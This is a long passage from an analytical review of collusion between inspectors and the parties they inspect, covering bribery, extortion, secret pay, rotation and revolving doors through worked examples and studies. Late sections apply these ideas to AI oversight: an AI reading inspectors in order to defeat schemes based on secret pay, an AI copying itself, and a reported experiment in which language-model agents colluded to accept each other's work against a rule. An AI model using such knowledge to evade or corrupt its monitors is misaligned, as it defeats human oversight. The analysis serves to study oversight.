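If the principal cannot impose such a penalty, it has to choose which kinds of corruption to prevent. Polinsky and Shavell judge each kind by its effect on deterrence. If offenders can settle for a bribe of half the fine, they in effect face half the fine. Dishonest officers also weaken deterrence when they take money from innocent people. If an offender expects to pay $1,000 and an innocent person expects to lose $200 to such officers, breaking the law costs only $800 more than obeying it.

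In their main numerical example, the best reward is $638, just low enough to make framing unprofitable. Stopping bribery would take a reward of $8,000, so bribery continues, and a detected offender pays a $7,546 bribe instead of a $10,000 fine. In a variant, officers have less bargaining power, so bribes are smaller and weaken deterrence more, and officers have fewer chances to frame people. The best reward is then $9,600, which stops bribery, but innocent people whom an officer can frame pay her $9,386 to avoid it. In the model, the best reward never lies between the level at which framing becomes profitable and the level at which bribery stops, because both bribery and extortion occur in that range. Raising the reward within it increases bribes for many offenders and extortion payments for fewer innocent people, so the state should keep raising it until bribery stops.

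Polinsky and Shavell also conclude, to their surprise, that the state should not fine extortion. If the officer demands money despite the fine, the innocent victim ends up paying more. If the fine deters her, she frames him instead, because she profits from that too, and he is even worse off. They name two cases in which this conclusion may fail. Officers may have to work to create situations in which they can frame people, and a fine would make that work less worthwhile. Victims may also be unable to tell which officers are bluffing, and a fine would then protect those whose officers would not have framed them.

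### Whether to tolerate bribery or extortion

In *Bribery vs. extortion* (a 2008 working paper published in 2010), Khalil, Lawarrée and Yun reach the firmer conclusion that the principal may do well to allow some bribery but should never allow extortion. Someone who pays a bribe has usually done something wrong, so the bribe acts as a weak penalty. Extortion takes money from someone who has done what the principal wanted, which discourages him from doing it again.

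Khalil and colleagues assume that an inspector can hide evidence on her own but needs the inspected party's help to forge it. A police officer, for example, can throw away a drunk driver's blood sample by herself, but she needs the driver's cooperation to replace it with a clean one. In a workplace, an inspector who has found nothing could join with the worker to forge proof that he worked hard. To prevent that, the principal must pay her for admitting that she found nothing. But an inspector who holds real proof of hard work can now threaten to hide it and collect that payment, unless the worker gives her a share of his bonus. If nobody could forge evidence, she would earn nothing for an empty report, so her threat would not be credible. Reducing the payment removes the threat but allows some bribery, which they think is sometimes better for the principal.

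Khalil and colleagues differ from Polinsky and Shavell partly because their principal also sets the worker's wage. The principal can narrow the gap between the worker's pay with and without proof of hard work, which leaves less to extort. A state that fines drivers has no such wage to adjust. They also find that extortion is less of a problem when the inspected party has good alternatives elsewhere, and suggest that this is one reason extortion is more common in poor countries.

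Vafaï, in *The Design of Institutions*, shows that extortion can be worth tolerating when the inspector is probably honest. Suppose a worker will work hard only if doing so raises his expected pay by 10. Half the time, the inspector finds proof of whether he worked hard or shirked, and she is honest with probability 0.8. A dishonest inspector threatens to hide proof of hard work and takes the worker's whole bonus. If the principal tolerates this, it must raise the bonus to make up for the times the worker loses it, which brings its expected cost to 10/0.8, or 12.5. To prevent extortion, it must pay the worker as much for an empty report as for proof of hard work, so that he loses pay only when the inspector proves he shirked. That costs 10/0.5, or 20. Under these two schemes, tolerating extortion is cheaper whenever the inspector is more likely to be honest than to find proof.

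### Paying honest and corrupt inspectors alike

Kofman and Lawarrée (1996) argue that when the principal cannot tell which inspectors are honest, a reward large enough to stop the corrupt ones from taking bribes also goes to inspectors who would have told the truth without it. If most inspectors are honest, it may be cheaper to let the others take bribes.

In the trench example, the stake G is 100 and the reward that prevents bribery, kG, is 60. Suppose seven inspectors in ten are honest. If the town offers no reward, the dishonest inspectors hide three proofs of sand in ten, and the town overpays the contractor by 100 each time, an average loss of 30 per proof. Rewarding every inspector who finds proof would cost 60 per proof. If h is the share of honest inspectors, tolerating bribery costs (1 − h)G and preventing it costs kG, so the town should tolerate bribery when h > 1 − k, which here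 means when more than 40% of inspectors are honest.

This departs from Tirole's equivalence principle, under which the town can always write the final payments into the contract and make the bribe unnecessary. Under tolerance, a corrupt inspector who finds sand gets a bribe, while an honest one gets her ordinary wage. The town cannot write that difference into a contract, because every inspector would claim to be corrupt if the contract paid corrupt inspectors more. Khalil and colleagues list other limits on contracts that can have the same effect, such as an inspector whose effort the principal can't observe, or a principal that cannot commit to the original terms.

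The case for tolerance depends on the town losing no more than the contractor gains. If a hidden finding costs the principal L, tolerance is cheaper only when (1 − h)L < kG. If each missing proof cost the town 1,000 instead of 100, tolerance would be cheaper only if more than 94% of inspectors were honest. A principal looking for locked fire exits, or for a copy that an AI system has made of itself, may well stand to lose far more than the agent gains. The calculation also treats the honest share h as fixed, but an agency known to ignore bribes may attract the wrong applicants, as a capitulation wage does.

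### Performance pay for tax collectors in Punjab

Khan, Khwaja and Olken (2016), in *Tax Farming Redux*, tested rewards on a large scale in Punjab, Pakistan. They randomly assigned 482 property-tax units to a control group or one of three performance-pay schemes. One scheme rewarded collectors only for revenue, and the other two also took account of factors such as taxpayer satisfaction and the accuracy of assessments.

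After two years, revenue in the units with performance pay was 9.4 log points (roughly 10%) higher than in the control group, having grown 46% faster. The scheme based on revenue alone raised revenue the most, by 12.9 log points, and did little worse than the others on satisfaction and accuracy.

Most of the extra revenue came from a few properties that the collectors began to tax at close to their true value. Most owners paid no more tax than before but reported paying higher bribes. Khan and colleagues think that performance pay gave the collectors more bargaining power. An owner whose property was undervalued in the tax records now had to compensate the collector for a lost bonus as well as for his silence. If they could not agree on a bribe, the owner paid the full tax.

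Polinsky and Shavell's model implies the same pattern when a reward is too small to stop bribery, because the bribe must cover the forgone reward. The higher bribe has some use in that model because it makes evasion more expensive. The results therefore support rewards much more strongly as a way to raise revenue than as a way to make inspectors honest. Revenue is also unusually easy to reward, because the treasury can count it. A principal that wants accurate safety reports has no such total to check, and an inspector paid per violation could earn more by inventing violations.

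### Letting the bribe-giver go free

In 2011 Kaushik Basu, then chief economic adviser to the Indian government, proposed making it legal to pay harassment bribes, which people pay to get something they are already entitled to, such as a permit or a tax refund. He also wanted to increase the penalty for taking such a bribe and return the money to the victim if the official was convicted. Indian law treated both sides as criminals, so both had a reason to keep quiet. Under Basu's proposal, the victim would gain by reporting the official as soon as the permit was issued. An official who foresaw this would be less likely to ask for money.

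Polinsky and Shavell's argument against fining extortion may not apply to Basu's official. A police officer who can no longer extort money may still earn a reward by framing someone. Basu's official earns nothing by withholding a permit, so a fine may lead him to issue it.

The proposal is less effective against bribes that conceal violations. A restaurant owner who has paid a tax inspector to ignore his second set of books can't report her without drawing attention to the books. He would need immunity for the tax fraud as well as the bribe, and if he could count on both, he would have little reason to pay his taxes.

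Abbink and co-authors (2014), in *Letting the Briber Go Free*, tested Basu's idea of exempting the bribe-giver from punishment in a laboratory experiment. They found that the exemption could substantially reduce corrupt demands. The effect was weaker when bribe-givers stood to gain little money from reporting, and weaker again when officials could retaliate against those who reported them.

Retaliation matters because the threat of it can deter a complaint that would otherwise be worth making. Suppose a shopkeeper has paid 10 for a permit, and a complaint has an even chance of getting the money back but takes time and trouble worth 1 to him. He gains 4 on average by complaining, so an official who can credibly threaten him with a loss of 5 will keep him quiet. Someone who needs a permit only once may be willing to complain, but a factory owner who will face the same inspector next year has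 more to fear.

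## Reports that cannot be checked, and secrets between briber and inspector

Often an inspector has only an opinion to offer, which is called soft information. For example, the town's inspector might take no samples, but walk over the site and say whether she thinks the ground is sand or rock. Tirole wrote in 1986 that if she and the contractor collude, "soft information becomes useless" (quoted in Cont's *Monitoring with Collusion and the Value of Information*).

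When the inspector had samples, the town could safely pay more for a short trench on proven rock, because nobody could produce proof of rock from a sandy site. If the town accepts her word without proof, she and the contractor will say "rock" whatever she thinks, and share the extra money. The town can prevent this only by making their combined pay for a given trench the same whatever she says. The town is then in effect dealing with one party who knows the ground, and it learns no more than it would from the contractor alone.

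This argument assumes that the pair can pass money to each other without loss. Baliga (1999) showed that an opinion can still be useful if they cannot. In the trench example, the contractor's stake is 100 and k is 0.6. He knows what the inspector knows, so the town can ask them both and penalise them if their answers differ. On sand, it pays her 60 if both say she recognised the sand, and lets him keep his 100 if both say she didn't. If she did recognise it, he can deliver at most 60 for her silence. If she didn't, they have no reason to pretend that she did, because he would lose 100 and she would gain only 60. The town saves 40 each time she recognises sand, and would save nothing if k were 1.

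In Baliga's model, the inspector learns either the truth or nothing. Cont also lets her make mistakes, and finds that her opinion is worthless to the principal if side payments reach her in full, or if part of their value is lost but she is wrong too often. Evidence that the inspector and the briber can forge together is worth no more to the principal than her opinion.

### Bargaining with someone who knows more

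The argument against soft information also assumes that the inspector and the contractor know the same things. *Collusion, Delegation and Supervision with Soft Information* (Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort, 2003) drops this assumption but assumes that side payments lose no value in transfer. The inspector has only a noisy signal of the contractor's costs, while the contractor knows both his costs and her signal. She makes him a take-it-or-leave-it offer.

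Suppose a metre of trench costs the contractor $1,000 to dig in sand and $2,000 in rock. The town pays a contractor who reports rock exactly $2,000 a metre. A contractor on sand could also report rock and keep $1,000 a metre, so the town must give him the same surplus to report sand truthfully. If the inspector's signal points to rock, the town asks a contractor who reports rock for 60 metres, which gives a contractor on sand a surplus of $60,000. If the signal points to sand, the town is more likely to have to pay the surplus and less likely to get the trench on rock. It therefore asks for only 20 metres on rock, and the surplus falls to $20,000.

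A contractor on sand therefore gains 40 if the inspector says "rock" when her signal points to sand. To outbid him, the town pays her 40 if she says "sand" and he admits to being on sand. It recovers the money by fining her 40 if she says "sand" and he says he is on rock. If half the sites with a sand signal are actually sand, compared with a third of all sites, her reward and fine cancel out on average.

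On sand, the contractor and the inspector gain nothing jointly by changing her report, since he would gain 40 and she would lose 40. On rock, both would be willing to change it, because she would escape the fine and the town would cover his costs either way. But she doesn't know that he is on rock. If she promises to say "rock" whenever he does, a contractor on sand can also say "rock", dig 60 metres and keep 60 instead of 20. To get him to admit he is on sand, she would have to pay him 40 more. She would then save 40 on rock and lose 40 on sand, and the two are equally likely, so the deal is worth nothing to her.

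If the inspector is risk-neutral, this costs the town nothing, and it does as well as if it had seen her signal itself.

### Why a better-informed inspector can be worth less

As the signal improves, the inspector is fined less often, so each fine must be larger to fund the rewards. A risk-averse inspector would pay more than the fine costs on average to avoid the risk of it, which makes a deal with the contractor attractive again. To prevent the deal, the town has to lower the fine, and the fines then no longer cover the rewards.

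The table applies Faure-Grimaud and colleagues' formula to the trench example. It keeps the stake at 40 and assumes that the 40 metres the town gives up on rock are worth 30 more to the town than they would cost. The gain is the town's average per signal of sand, compared with ignoring the inspector and always asking for 60 metres on rock.

| Chance that a signal of sand is right | Fine if she is risk-neutral | Town's gain | Fine if she is risk-averse | Town's gain |
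|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 | 5 | 13 | −9 |
| 80% | 160 | 26 | 36 | 1.2 |
| 90% | 360 | 33 | 58 | 2.8 |
| 99% | 3,960 | 39 | 145 | 1.1 |

With a risk-averse inspector, the town's gain at first rises as the signal becomes more accurate, because the town less often gives up a useful trench on rock. The gain later falls because the town pays the reward nearly every time and hardly ever collects the fine. If the signal were never wrong, the town would pay the inspector everything it saved on the contractor.

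In the full model, the town also adjusts the lengths it asks for, and can always ignore a poor signal. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues find that a perfect signal is then worth nothing, just like a useless one, and that the best signal has an accuracy between the two. As accuracy rises, the town's payoff falls most steeply just before the signal becomes perfect. The fines are a weak point, because few inspectors could pay 3,960 for one wrong opinion.

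In an earlier paper, *A theory of supervision with endogenous transaction costs* (1998), the same economists show that the best contract looks like one for hard evidence with a fixed loss on side payments. The loss depends on the accuracy of the signal, the stake and the inspector's risk aversion.

### Letting the inspector hire the contractor

The town could also pay the inspector a single sum for the finished trench and let her hire the contractor. In Faure-Grimaud and colleagues' model, this arrangement does as well for the town as the best contract it could write with both of them.

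By dealing with the contractor directly, the town can decide what he gets if he turns down the inspector's secret offer, but it has no use for this power. Suppose it guaranteed a contractor on sand a surplus of 60. The inspector would then lose nothing by leaving him 60 in return for the truth, and the bargaining problem that protects the town would disappear. The town wants him to have as little as possible to fall back on, and an inspector who hires him herself will already ensure this.

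However, the model assumes that the pair can enforce a secret deal as reliably as a legal subcontract. If they can't, or if the inspector is probably honest, Faure-Grimaud and colleagues expect the town to do better by contracting with both directly.

The result also depends on what the inspector knows. Celik, in a 2001 draft published in 2009, gives a counterexample in which the inspector learns for certain which group of types the contractor belongs to, but not his exact type. She might know, for instance, that the ground is sand or clay, not rock. The principal then does strictly better by contracting with both the inspector and the contractor. Asseyer (2020) asks whether delegation is still the right response to collusion when the principal can influence what the inspector learns.

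### Keeping the inspector's pay secret

The contractor's private knowledge happens to protect the town, but a principal can also create a secret deliberately. In *Making Corruption Harder*, Ortner and Chassang (2018) propose that the principal vary inspectors' pay at random and tell each inspector only her own, so that a briber doesn't know how much to offer.

Suppose a factory owner saves 40 by locking the fire exits, and loses 100 in orders if an auditor reports him. The clothing brand catches half of all false reports and dismisses the auditors who wrote them. If the brand pays every auditor 80 above the market wage, an auditor who lies loses 40 on average. The owner must then pay her at least the 40 he saved to keep her silent, so he gains nothing by locking the exits.

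Now suppose the brand pays the premium of 80 to four auditors in ten and nothing extra to the others. If the owner offers a bribe of 40, they all accept. If he offers a token sum, six in ten accept, but the other four report him, which costs him 40 on average. Either way, he gains nothing by locking the exits. The average premium has fallen from 80 to 32, and the brand could bring it down to about 19 by using many different premiums instead of two.

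The brand could instead recheck some auditors' work more often than others'. Ortner and Chassang think this may be more practical, because unequal pay for the same job can seem unfair, while extra checks do little harm to an honest auditor. They compare it to Operation Ampscam in New York, in which police officers posed as inspectors of electrical installations and arrested contractors who tried to bribe them. Once contractors know that some inspectors are police officers, offering even a small bribe becomes risky.

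Secret pay can also backfire. Auditors already differ in how much they mind lying, and the owner can't see this either. Unequal pay helps if most auditors have few scruples, but equal pay is better if scruples are common and few auditors would accept a small bribe. This is probably because paying some auditors less creates more who would accept a small bribe, and the owner can gamble on getting one of them. Ortner and Chassang show that some randomness in pay helps whenever the owner's best bribe under equal pay would be no more than half of what a report costs him.

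Since the brand can't observe scruples, they suggest a trial in which it gives a few auditors the more varied pay, at the same average cost, and checks whether they report more violations before the factories have adjusted. If they do, the brand should make pay more varied. Comparing total reports under the old and new schemes could mislead the brand, because a fall might mean fewer violations or more bribes.

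### Secrets that make a deal look suspicious

Ortner and Chassang's scheme works by discouraging the violation itself. Stapenhurst and Clausen (2026), in *Turning Bribes into Lemons*, point out that it fails if an inspector sometimes finds damaging evidence against people who tried to comply. Someone facing such evidence always gains by offering at least a small bribe, in case the inspector is one who would accept it.

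In *Sweet Lemons* (2020), von Negenborn and Pollrich make the inspected party's payments random too. The principal draws both sides' payments, tells only the inspector the result, and then asks each side to report. The paper shows that a principal can achieve with a corruptible inspector whatever it could achieve if her signal were public. Bargaining over a bribe fails as trade can fail in a used-car market, where a buyer worries that a seller who accepts a low price has a bad car.

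The scheme needs unlimited rewards and punishments, but Stapenhurst and Clausen give a version that doesn't. Suppose concealment is worth $60,000 to the restaurant owner, and the inspector has his second set of books. The treasury tosses a coin and shows only her the result. If it lands heads, she gets $30,000 for handing over the books and he gets nothing. If it lands tails, she gets nothing and the treasury pays him $60,000.

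If he offers her less than $30,000, she accepts only on tails, when he would have received $60,000 without paying her. If he offers $30,000 or more, she always accepts, but he keeps at most $30,000, which is what he would receive on average if she handed over the books. Either way, a bribe gains him nothing. The treasury pays $45,000 on average, compared with $60,000 for an ordinary reward when k is one.

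Stapenhurst and Clausen reduce the cost to $30,000 by giving the briber and the inspector each a random number that the other cannot see. If the inspector hands over the evidence, the one with the higher number wins $60,000, provided the lead is large enough. The required lead depends on another random draw, which neither has seen, and half the time nobody wins. A player with a very high number would rather let the evidence come out. So a player's willingness to deal suggests a low number, which gives the other player more reason to refuse. The same reasoning then applies to the remaining numbers, until neither player will deal. Stapenhurst and Clausen prove that no scheme can block every secret deal between two such players for less.

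Paying a tax cheat for being caught weakens the deterrent, so they also describe a version that gives the inspector better odds. In their example of a property developer, this adds only about 1% to the cost. They acknowledge that the scheme could still fail if people who deal with each other repeatedly value a reputation for cooperating more than one prize, or if someone bribes whoever runs the draw.

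### If the briber can work out the price

All these schemes work only if the inspected party doesn't know what the inspector would earn by reporting. Ortner and Chassang assume that the inspector can't prove what she earns, and note that a badly paid inspector gains by passing for a well-paid one. Stapenhurst and Clausen would give players decoy cards so that neither could believe what the other showed. These defences are designed for an inspector who wants to reveal her secret. An AI system that read people far better than any human might infer it from her manner, her spending or her reaction to a hint. The published models don't cover this case, so the conclusions below extend them.

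If the factory owner could always tell which auditors had the premium, he would pay the others almost nothing and keep his 40. Six in ten auditors would be without it, so he would gain 24 on average by locking the exits. The restaurant owner would bribe the inspector whenever the coin landed heads, so the evidence would disappear half the time.

The cheapest scheme leaves the factory owner with exactly nothing to gain from bribery, so even imperfect guesses about the auditors make it profitable. If his guess about each auditor is right 80% of the time, he gains about 14 on average. The brand can restore deterrence by paying the premium to more auditors.

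| How often the owner guesses right | Share of auditors who need the premium | Average premium |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (no better than chance) | 40% | 32 |
| 80% | 73% | 58 |
| 90% | 86% | 69 |
| 100% | 100% | 80 |

The brand can't solve the problem by hiding the premium from the auditor too. If she learned only afterwards whether she had it, she would value it at its average of 32 and expect to lose 16 by lying. The owner could work that out and would again gain 24. For the scheme to work, the auditor has to know whether she has the premium without the owner knowing, so it is always vulnerable to an owner who can tell what she knows.

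In Faure-Grimaud and colleagues' model, the opposite kind of ignorance protects the town, since the inspector doesn't know the contractor's costs. Being able to read her would not help the contractor. But if he were on rock and could prove it to her in private, he would get the deal that her uncertainty otherwise prevents. A system that could prove facts about itself to an inspector, or get her to believe them, might remove that protection too.

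A principal that can't rely on either kind of secret must again pay every inspector enough to outbid the bribe. It may still be able to make the system's guesses less accurate, for example by passing questions and answers in writing and withholding the inspectors' names. In the factory example, reducing the owner's accuracy from 90% to 80% would save the brand about 10 per auditor.

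## Rotating inspectors and restricting their later jobs

Most of the models so far assume that the inspector and the inspected party can rely on each other's promises. Since no court will enforce a bribe, such trust usually requires repeated dealings, as Tirole noted. Someone who does a favour now can expect one in return later, and after a few deals each side holds evidence that could ruin the other. A principal can try to prevent these relationships from forming by rotating inspectors. Some customs administrations, for example, transfer officials between offices at regular intervals, according to a review of the practice by U4, an anti-corruption research centre.

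### How much a briber can credibly promise

Standard reasoning about repeated dealings, applied to the trench example, shows what rotation could save. Suppose a contractor digs regularly for the town, always on sand, and the inspector finds proof of the sand every time. Hiding the proof is worth G to him. He promises to pay her after she files an empty report. After each job, they meet again with probability δ. If he breaks his promise, she reports everything she finds from then on.

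Let b be what he spends on each bribe. By cheating her, he saves b now but loses G − b at every later meeting. He can expect δ/(1 − δ) more meetings on average, so he pays only if

b ≤ (G − b) × δ/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to b ≤ δG. She has no reason to believe a promise of more than that. Since she receives only k for each unit he spends, the reward that outbids his largest credible promise is

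r = kδG.

If G is 100 and k is 0.6, lowering δ from 0.9 to 0.3 cuts the reward from 54 to 18. The limit is the same if he pays in advance, because she might then take the money and report him anyway.

If the inspector finds proof on only one job in ten, as in the original example, the contractor has less future business to protect and his promises are worth less. The necessary reward is then about $28,000 when δ is 0.9 and $2,500 when δ is 0.3. The town pays it on one job in ten, so rotation saves about $2,600 per inspection. If rotation has no other benefit, the town should not spend more than that on it.

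If the inspector can sell the contractor the only soil samples for cash, neither has to trust the other to keep a promise, so the town must still offer the full reward of 60. If each holds evidence against the other, they can also enforce a deal after they have stopped meeting.

David Martimort applied similar reasoning to whole agencies in *The Life Cycle of Regulatory Agencies* (1999). In his model, an agency and an industry become better at colluding as their relationship ages, and the legislature responds by leaving the agency less discretion.

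### When inspectors hear about each other's deals

Rotation replaces the inspector but not the contractor. If new inspectors can find out whether the contractor paid their predecessors as promised, he has a reputation to protect and may keep his promises even to an inspector he will never meet again.

Suppose he faces 19 more inspections on average, and each finds proof of sand. If he breaks a promise, he loses 100 − b at each later inspection by someone who knows about it. The table shows this calculation for several ways of assigning inspectors.

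| Who inspects | Expected later inspections by someone who knows he cheated | Largest credible bribe | Reward needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same inspector every time | 19 | 95 | 57 |
| One of five inspectors at random, who never compare notes | 3.8 | 79 | 48 |
| A new inspector every time, with a one-in-five chance that all her successors hear of a broken promise | 3.8 | 79 | 48 |
| A new inspector every time, whose successors always hear | 19 | 95 | 57 |
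| A new inspector every time, whose successors never hear | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Rotation therefore saves little if the same few inspectors keep coming back, or if there is even a modest chance that later inspectors hear about the contractor's payments. To get the full benefit, the town needs inspectors who never return and never discuss those payments with their successors. But it also wants them to pass on what they have learned about the contractor, and it may be hard to allow this without letting them discuss the payments too.

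This could be a serious problem for inspecting an advanced AI system, because one system might deal with every inspector for years and few people might be qualified to inspect it. The row with five inspectors may then be more realistic than the last row.

Rotation has another advantage when evidence survives an inspection. If the restaurant owner keeps his second set of books, the next inspector may find what her predecessor ignored, and the owner will have to bribe her too.

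### Laboratory tests of rotation

The German federal government issued a directive in 1998 to rotate staff in posts exposed to corruption. Abbink (1999) tested the policy in a laboratory in *Staff Rotation*, a working paper published in 2004. The participants' instructions did not mention bribery. In each of 30 rounds, a participant playing a firm could offer one playing an official up to 9 talers, the experiment's currency. If the official accepted, she received three times the amount, and both players ran a 0.3% risk of losing all their earnings and dropping out. The official then made either an honest decision or a damaging one. Compared with the honest decision, the damaging one gave the firm 20 more talers, gave the official 6 fewer, and cost each of the 16 other participants 3.

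In an earlier experiment, 18 pairs stayed together throughout this game. Abbink had 54 new participants change partners at random after every round.

| | Fixed partners | Changing partners |
|---|---|---|
| Average offer (talers) | 2.93 | 1.65 |
| Share of damaging decisions | 43.3% | 14.3% |

Officials who changed partners received smaller offers and were less likely to reciprocate when they received one. Firms still offered bribes in a third of the rounds, even though a purely selfish official would take a stranger's money and decide honestly, and a selfish firm would therefore offer nothing. Some people evidently keep their word to strangers, or expect others to, so a reward of kδG may be too small.

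The experiment tested rotation under favourable conditions, because the players could not recognise each other and so could not build reputations. It also left out the costs of rotation, which Abbink expects to include retraining and higher pay for officials who must be able to do several jobs.

Later experiments found that rotation reduces the harm from bribery, but had mixed results on whether it discourages offers. Bühren (2020), in *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, found that officials in both countries more often took a bribe and did nothing in return when the firm was a stranger. German participants playing firms anticipated this and offered bribes less often. Fisar, Krčál and colleagues (2020), in *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle*, studied officials who were committed to reciprocating any bribe they accepted. Rotation did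 not change the share of firms that offered bribes, but officials accepted fewer bribes and made fewer damaging decisions.

### Familiar auditors and lost expertise

The effect of familiarity looks smaller outside the laboratory. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 audits of working conditions that one company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. When the team included someone who had audited the factory before, it reported 4% fewer violations, or about 6.2 instead of 6.5.

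Factories tend to improve from one audit to the next, so returning auditors, who can only appear at later audits, would tend to find fewer problems anyway. Short and colleagues allowed for this by comparing audits of the same factory and adjusting for how many it had already had. But they could not tell why familiar auditors reported less. Some may have taken bribes or become friends with the managers. Others may have rechecked known problems and missed new ones. The company also assigned auditors by language and availability rather than at random.

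Teams with longer-serving auditors, by contrast, reported more violations, although each extra year added less than the one before. Teams also reported 0.14 more violations for each additional training course their best-trained member had taken, so two courses were associated with about as large a difference as one familiar auditor. A clothing brand may therefore do better to move experienced auditors between factories than to replace them with beginners.

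Rotation may make auditors harder to corrupt, but if much of what an auditor knows concerns one client, a new auditor may also be easier to mislead. Italy requires listed companies to change their audit firm after at most nine years. Cameran and colleagues (2015), in *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?*, found that the quality of audited earnings was lower in the first three years after a change than in later years.

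### A job as a delayed bribe

Rotation does little to stop a payment that arrives after the inspector has left her post. Brezis and Weiss (1997) regard a later job that pays more than she could earn elsewhere as an implicit bribe, which is useful to firms that cannot safely pay open bribes.

An official who does a firm a favour in the hope of a later job has to trust the firm to reward her, but she can see whether it hired her predecessors. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, argue that the revolving door, the movement of staff between agencies and industry, publicly signals a firm's willingness to reward lenient regulators. Firms have to hide cash bribes, but they can build this reputation openly by hiring former officials.

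A job can also be an unusually cheap bribe. Suppose a firm pays a former official $50,000 a year more than she could earn elsewhere, but gets $40,000 of that back through her knowledge of the agency. The firm then spends only $10,000 to give her $50,000, so k is five. In the trench example, rewards stopped being worthwhile at a k of one.

*From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) looks for such favours at the US Patent and Trademark Office. Its examiners decide whether to grant patents, and many leave after a few years for better-paid work at the law firms that file the applications. Tabakovic and Wollmann linked more than a million applications to the examiners who handled them, and the examiners to their later employers.

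Patent examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to firms that later hired them. They probably didn't do this by choosing easy cases, because the patent office assigns applications more or less at random within each technical group. The extra patents also seem to have been weaker, since patents that examiners granted to future employers received 21% to 27% fewer citations from later patents.

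Examiners were lenient towards other possible employers too. They granted 6.2% to 11% more patents to firms in the same ZIP code as the firm that eventually hired them. The effects were strongest in years when firms were hiring, which fits the idea that examiners were trying to please anyone who might offer them a job. Tabakovic and Wollmann stress that this leniency requires no explicit agreement. Rotation gives little protection against it, because an official reassigned to another firm may want to work there too.

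*The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014), which used about 35,000 online CVs of current and former bank regulators, found, however, that more regulators left for the private sector when enforcement was strict. If they earned those jobs by being lenient, fewer should have left at such times. Lucca and colleagues think it likelier that banks hire regulators for their knowledge of the rules. That could cause a different problem, since regulators would gain from making the rules more complicated.

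They call their own test "admittedly naïve to some extent" because it compares staff movements with enforcement levels and does not track individual decisions. The patent study does track them, so it is better evidence about favours, but its findings may not apply to bank supervisors. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) also reports that conclusions in the literature differ between agencies.

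### What closing the revolving door would cost

The prospect of an industry job can make an official work harder. Che (1995), in *Revolving Doors and the Optimal Tolerance for Agency Collusion*, points out that an official who studies an industry to improve her chances of a job there may become a better regulator. She may also be stricter, to show the firm how capable she is. Even the hope of a corrupt deal can make an official look harder for violations, as in Mookherjee and Png's model of the pollution inspector.

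Long relationships can also support honest promises. For example, an electricity company may refuse to build a power station unless it trusts the regulator to let it recover the cost. Salant (1995), in *Behind the Revolving Door*, finds that firms have very little incentive to invest when their managers and regulators serve limited terms that coincide. Staggered terms and a revolving door can strengthen that incentive, because each side can then respond to the other's past actions.

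A ban on industry jobs would also make recruitment harder. De Chiara and Schwarz note that officials may accept a lower salary because they expect a well-paid job later, and that firms benefit from what former officials know. Agencies already struggle to keep people. Of the bank regulators who started in 1988, 88% stayed at least three years, compared with 64% of those who started two decades later, and the best educated tended to leave soonest. According to Chicago Booth's *How “Revolving Doors” between Banks and Regulators Could Improve Oversight*, Lucca and colleagues caution that limits on mobility could make retention worse. The same could happen with inspectors of AI systems, whose best alternative jobs would presumably be at AI companies.

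A cooling-off period is a milder restriction that makes an official wait before joining a firm she has regulated. The delay may achieve little by itself. If she values money 10% less for each year she waits, a two-year period reduces the value of a promised $50,000 to about $40,000. The firm can raise its offer to make up the difference, which costs it nothing extra in present value if it discounts future money at the same rate.

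The wait is more useful if it makes her less valuable to the firm. If her $40,000 worth of knowledge is out of date after two years, the firm bears the whole $50,000, and k falls from five to one. She may also doubt that the firm will keep its promise.

De Chiara and Schwarz propose making the restriction depend on what the official reported, and find that this is usually more efficient than a complete ban. For example, an auditor might be free to join a factory whose violations she had exposed, but not one she had cleared. This seems safest with hard information. If the brand had to rely on her opinion alone, she could criticise a good factory so that she would still be allowed to work there later.

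### Replacing one of two colluding AI agents

In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) used AI agents to test what happens when a principal replaces one member of a colluding pair. Two agents running on the same language model each checked a piece of code and then decided whether to accept the other's work. The rules allowed an agent to accept only after reading the other's complete log, but the agents could exchange only messages too short to hold a log, so they had to reject everything to obey the rules. However, they earned points for judging correctly whether the other had done the task properly, and accepting usually earned more than rejecting.

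Cahyono counted a pair as colluding once both agents had accepted each other's work in two rounds, then saved the pair's history and continued from that point with one thing changed. The experiment used 15 such pairs from each of three models.

When Cahyono stopped the reward and replaced one agent with a fresh copy, the newcomer never accepted, so the mutual acceptance ended. The remaining agent still accepted 56% to 99% of the time, depending on the model. When the reward continued, many newcomers learned to accept too.

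| Model | Collusion returned within five rounds, one agent replaced | Collusion returned within five rounds, both replaced |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 15 of 30 runs | 2 of 15 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 13 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |

Collusion still returned in 69 of 90 runs that brought in a newcomer from a different model. Erasing both agents' memories ended it completely if the reward had also stopped. Cahyono also removed the limit on messages, so that the agents could obey the rule and still accept good work. The colluding agents then read the logs and accepted only 2 of 135 pieces of work with planted faults.

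These results matter most for AI systems that check one another's work, and much less for human inspectors. Neither agent paid the other, and the rule they broke made their job impossible. They also showed little of the loyalty that a side contract needs. In a smaller test with GPT-6-Luna, an auditor asked the agents whether they had received the complete log, and none of them lied, although telling the truth lost their partner points. The agents also kept a full transcript of their dealings, which people do not, and a principal cannot erase a human inspector's memory.

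The experiment does illustrate a more general weakness of rotation, since a newcomer may learn the same behaviour if she still gains from it. If a new tax inspector earns the same wage as her predecessor and the restaurant owner is known for keeping his promises, she has the same reason to take his bribe.

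## Using several inspectors

A town that worries about bribery can send more than one inspector. They may all hold the same evidence, each hold a different part of it, or work in sequence, with the second checking the first. The town hopes the contractor will then have to win over several people who don't trust each other.

### Several inspectors with the same evidence

In the trench example, the contractor's stake G is 100 (in thousands of dollars) and k is 0.6, so by the rule r ≥ kG a single inspector needs a reward of at least 60.

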